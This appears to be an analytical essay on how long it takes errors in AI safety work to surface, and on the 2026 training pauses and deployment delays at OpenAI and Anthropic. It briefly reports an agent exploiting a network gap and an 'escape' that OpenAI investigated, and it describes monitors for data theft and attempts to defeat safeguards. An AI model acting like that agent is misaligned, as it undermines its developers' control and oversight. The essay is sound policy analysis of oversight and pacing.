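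The improvement from months to minutes is smaller than it looks, because the 15 minutes covers only the time from the agent's use of the gap to the alert. The gap itself may have existed for much longer. OpenAI had spent much of August tightening its network controls, but this work either missed the gap or did not cover the environment where the agent was running.

These cases probably also understate m for errors in general. Errors that nobody has found have no discovery date, so they are left out, which also makes recent retractions look quick. The monitor checks for things like unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, so it would not flag ten studies that share a false assumption.

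### How soon the decisions come

OpenAI's handling of Astra gives an idea of D. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this level and that its safeguards were good enough for release, although a new round of testing against attacks was still under way. OpenAI had released the model by 11 September, as Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

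At most 35 days therefore passed between the first public warning and the release, even though OpenAI had deliberately slowed down. In that time, about a third of the errors in the new safety work would surface if m were 60 days, and about 80% if m were 15 days. These figures do not describe the whole safety assessment, because testing before 7 August would have found some errors.

Developers often make important decisions about a model before releasing it. They let their own staff use it earlier, and staff may use it to build the next one. Brinton calculated from METR's data that between late February and late September 2026, the models available to most Anthropic employees were on average about five points ahead of the company's public models on a capability index (*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*). An error that surfaces shortly before release may be discovered too late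 to change how staff used the model in the preceding months.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 gave errors more time to surface:

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
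| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | First 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for good results.

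OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks and extend its monitoring. It also ran smaller training experiments to study the model's behaviour before restarting the largest run. It prioritised safety and alignment research when moving paused work to more secure systems. During the September pause, it investigated the escape and added two independent barriers.

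OpenAI has since made some of this permanent. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the evidence for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Before release, staff also go back over the alerts from internal use.

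*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that the company delayed training a model because it first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. No incident prompted the six-week delay. The 14-day wait is an experiment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would make such waits compulsory, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

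In the timing model, waiting w more days before a decision exposes a share 1 − 2^(−w/m) of the errors still hidden, however long the original wait was. If m is 60 days, waiting two more weeks exposes 15% of them, and waiting six more weeks exposes 38%.

### Why a six-week delay may gain only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

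The estimate of a two- or three-day delay comes from the group's computer model of how AI speeds up its own development. The forecasters compare when dangerous capabilities arrive with and without the six-week pause. The effect is small because Anthropic is postponing one training run while its staff and existing models can continue improving methods, so much of the progress still happens. Stopping all progress would have caused a 42-day delay, so a delay of two or three days implies that the pause prevents only about 6% of the progress expected in that time.

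Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The group's related estimates of waiting periods are medians of wide distributions, and any such forecast depends heavily on assumptions about how much AI contributes to research.

Waiting before each new model can be used in research has a larger effect, because the waits add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate how long such waits would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The last column below applies the timing model to the results:

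| Measure | Estimated postponement | Hidden errors that would surface in the added time, if m is 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) | 2–3% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days (superintelligence) | 35% |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days (superintelligence) | 77% |

D is therefore six weeks longer for the decision to start Anthropic's next training run, but hardly longer for decisions about the first dangerous models.

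Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly short. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that reaching the most dangerous capabilities would take six more generations, in which case the waits would total 84 days. They would gain less time than that total suggests, because researchers can continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

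### How much time would be enough

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, even with AI speeding up safety research.

Much of this disagreement can be expressed in terms of m, the time it takes for half of the errors to surface. If m is 60 days for the important errors, more than 98% of them surface within one extra year. If the most important errors are mistaken theories with an m of five years, only 13% surface within an extra year and 75% within an extra decade. The incidents at OpenAI cannot settle the disagreement, because they involved agents whose actions left traces in files and logs.

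AI could also shorten m by testing theories faster, in which case a shorter slowdown might be enough. A developer would then want AI to do as much checking as possible before it did much more capabilities research. Anthropic's 14-day wait roughly allows this, because it keeps a new model out of research meant to improve future models' capabilities but not out of safety research.

### If rivals continue

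The most common reply to calls for a slowdown is that rivals would carry on. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead that waits six weeks gives up half of it. If a less careful rival then reaches a dangerous capability first, whether errors surface in time depends on how long the rival tests, and the slower company's extra care has made only its own model safer.

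In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, citing concerns about what happens when one developer pauses alone (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic did not follow, maintaining that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

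Companies and countries would lose less ground by waiting if they agreed to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause at a staff meeting in September.

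One developer's delay could still influence the others. Amodei argues that companies copy one another's safety practices to attract staff and customers, and that a leading company has the most influence. But he accepts that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence doesn't justify the speedup if the copied practices are inadequate.

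A slowdown limited to the United States might also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since Chinese developers also make progress independently. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international deal. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

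### Errors that appear only in use

Some errors will not surface before a decision no matter how long people wait, because they depend on conditions that tests do not reproduce. If 20% of errors appear only in use, no value of D can raise the share found in time above 80%. Waiting can also do harm. *The Freeze Paradox* (QCon San Francisco, 2026), by two Netflix employees, describes how stopping all software releases after a failure leaves bugs and security holes unrepaired and creates a backlog of changes that then reaches users all at once.

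AI training could have a similar problem. annawang (2026) warns in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that if developers delay training while research continues, unused improvements pile up. The next model may then be a bigger jump, and testers would have more changes to consider when something goes wrong. annawang therefore proposes letting training continue but requiring the developer to register each saved version of a model with an auditor. Staff could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are hard to find quickly.

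Another option is to expand use gradually. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and its November system puts internal use before public release. Each stage can reveal errors before more people are exposed to them. But a model in internal use can reach OpenAI's source code, staff messages and infrastructure, so an error at that stage can do serious damage even with few users. Brinton would instead allow companies to use only publicly released models in their own research, so that outsiders could see what those models can do. That would give outsiders more chance to find errors but could expose the public to more of them.

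### Whether the extra time goes into checking

In the timing model, m depends on how hard people look for errors. Few errors surface during a delay if nobody uses it to check the work. If capabilities researchers keep producing results that the same reviewers have to examine, m may even rise.

What staff do during a delay is therefore the best evidence that it will help. OpenAI's August pause looks fairly good by this measure, since the company spent it on monitoring, security and tests of the model's behaviour. There is less evidence about Anthropic's delay. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, reads Amodei's essay as saying that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would add people to check new work and reduce the amount they have to check.

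A delay can end on a fixed date or when the evidence is good enough. A delay with a fixed end date is harder to shorten under pressure, but it can pass without anyone learning much. Waiting for evidence ties the delay to its purpose, but someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, even in theory. Reviewers would have to rely on disputed judgements while under strong pressure to let development continue, and might approve dangerous models. Finding a problem in time also doesn't help if the people in charge go ahead anyway, as NASA's managers did before both shuttle accidents.
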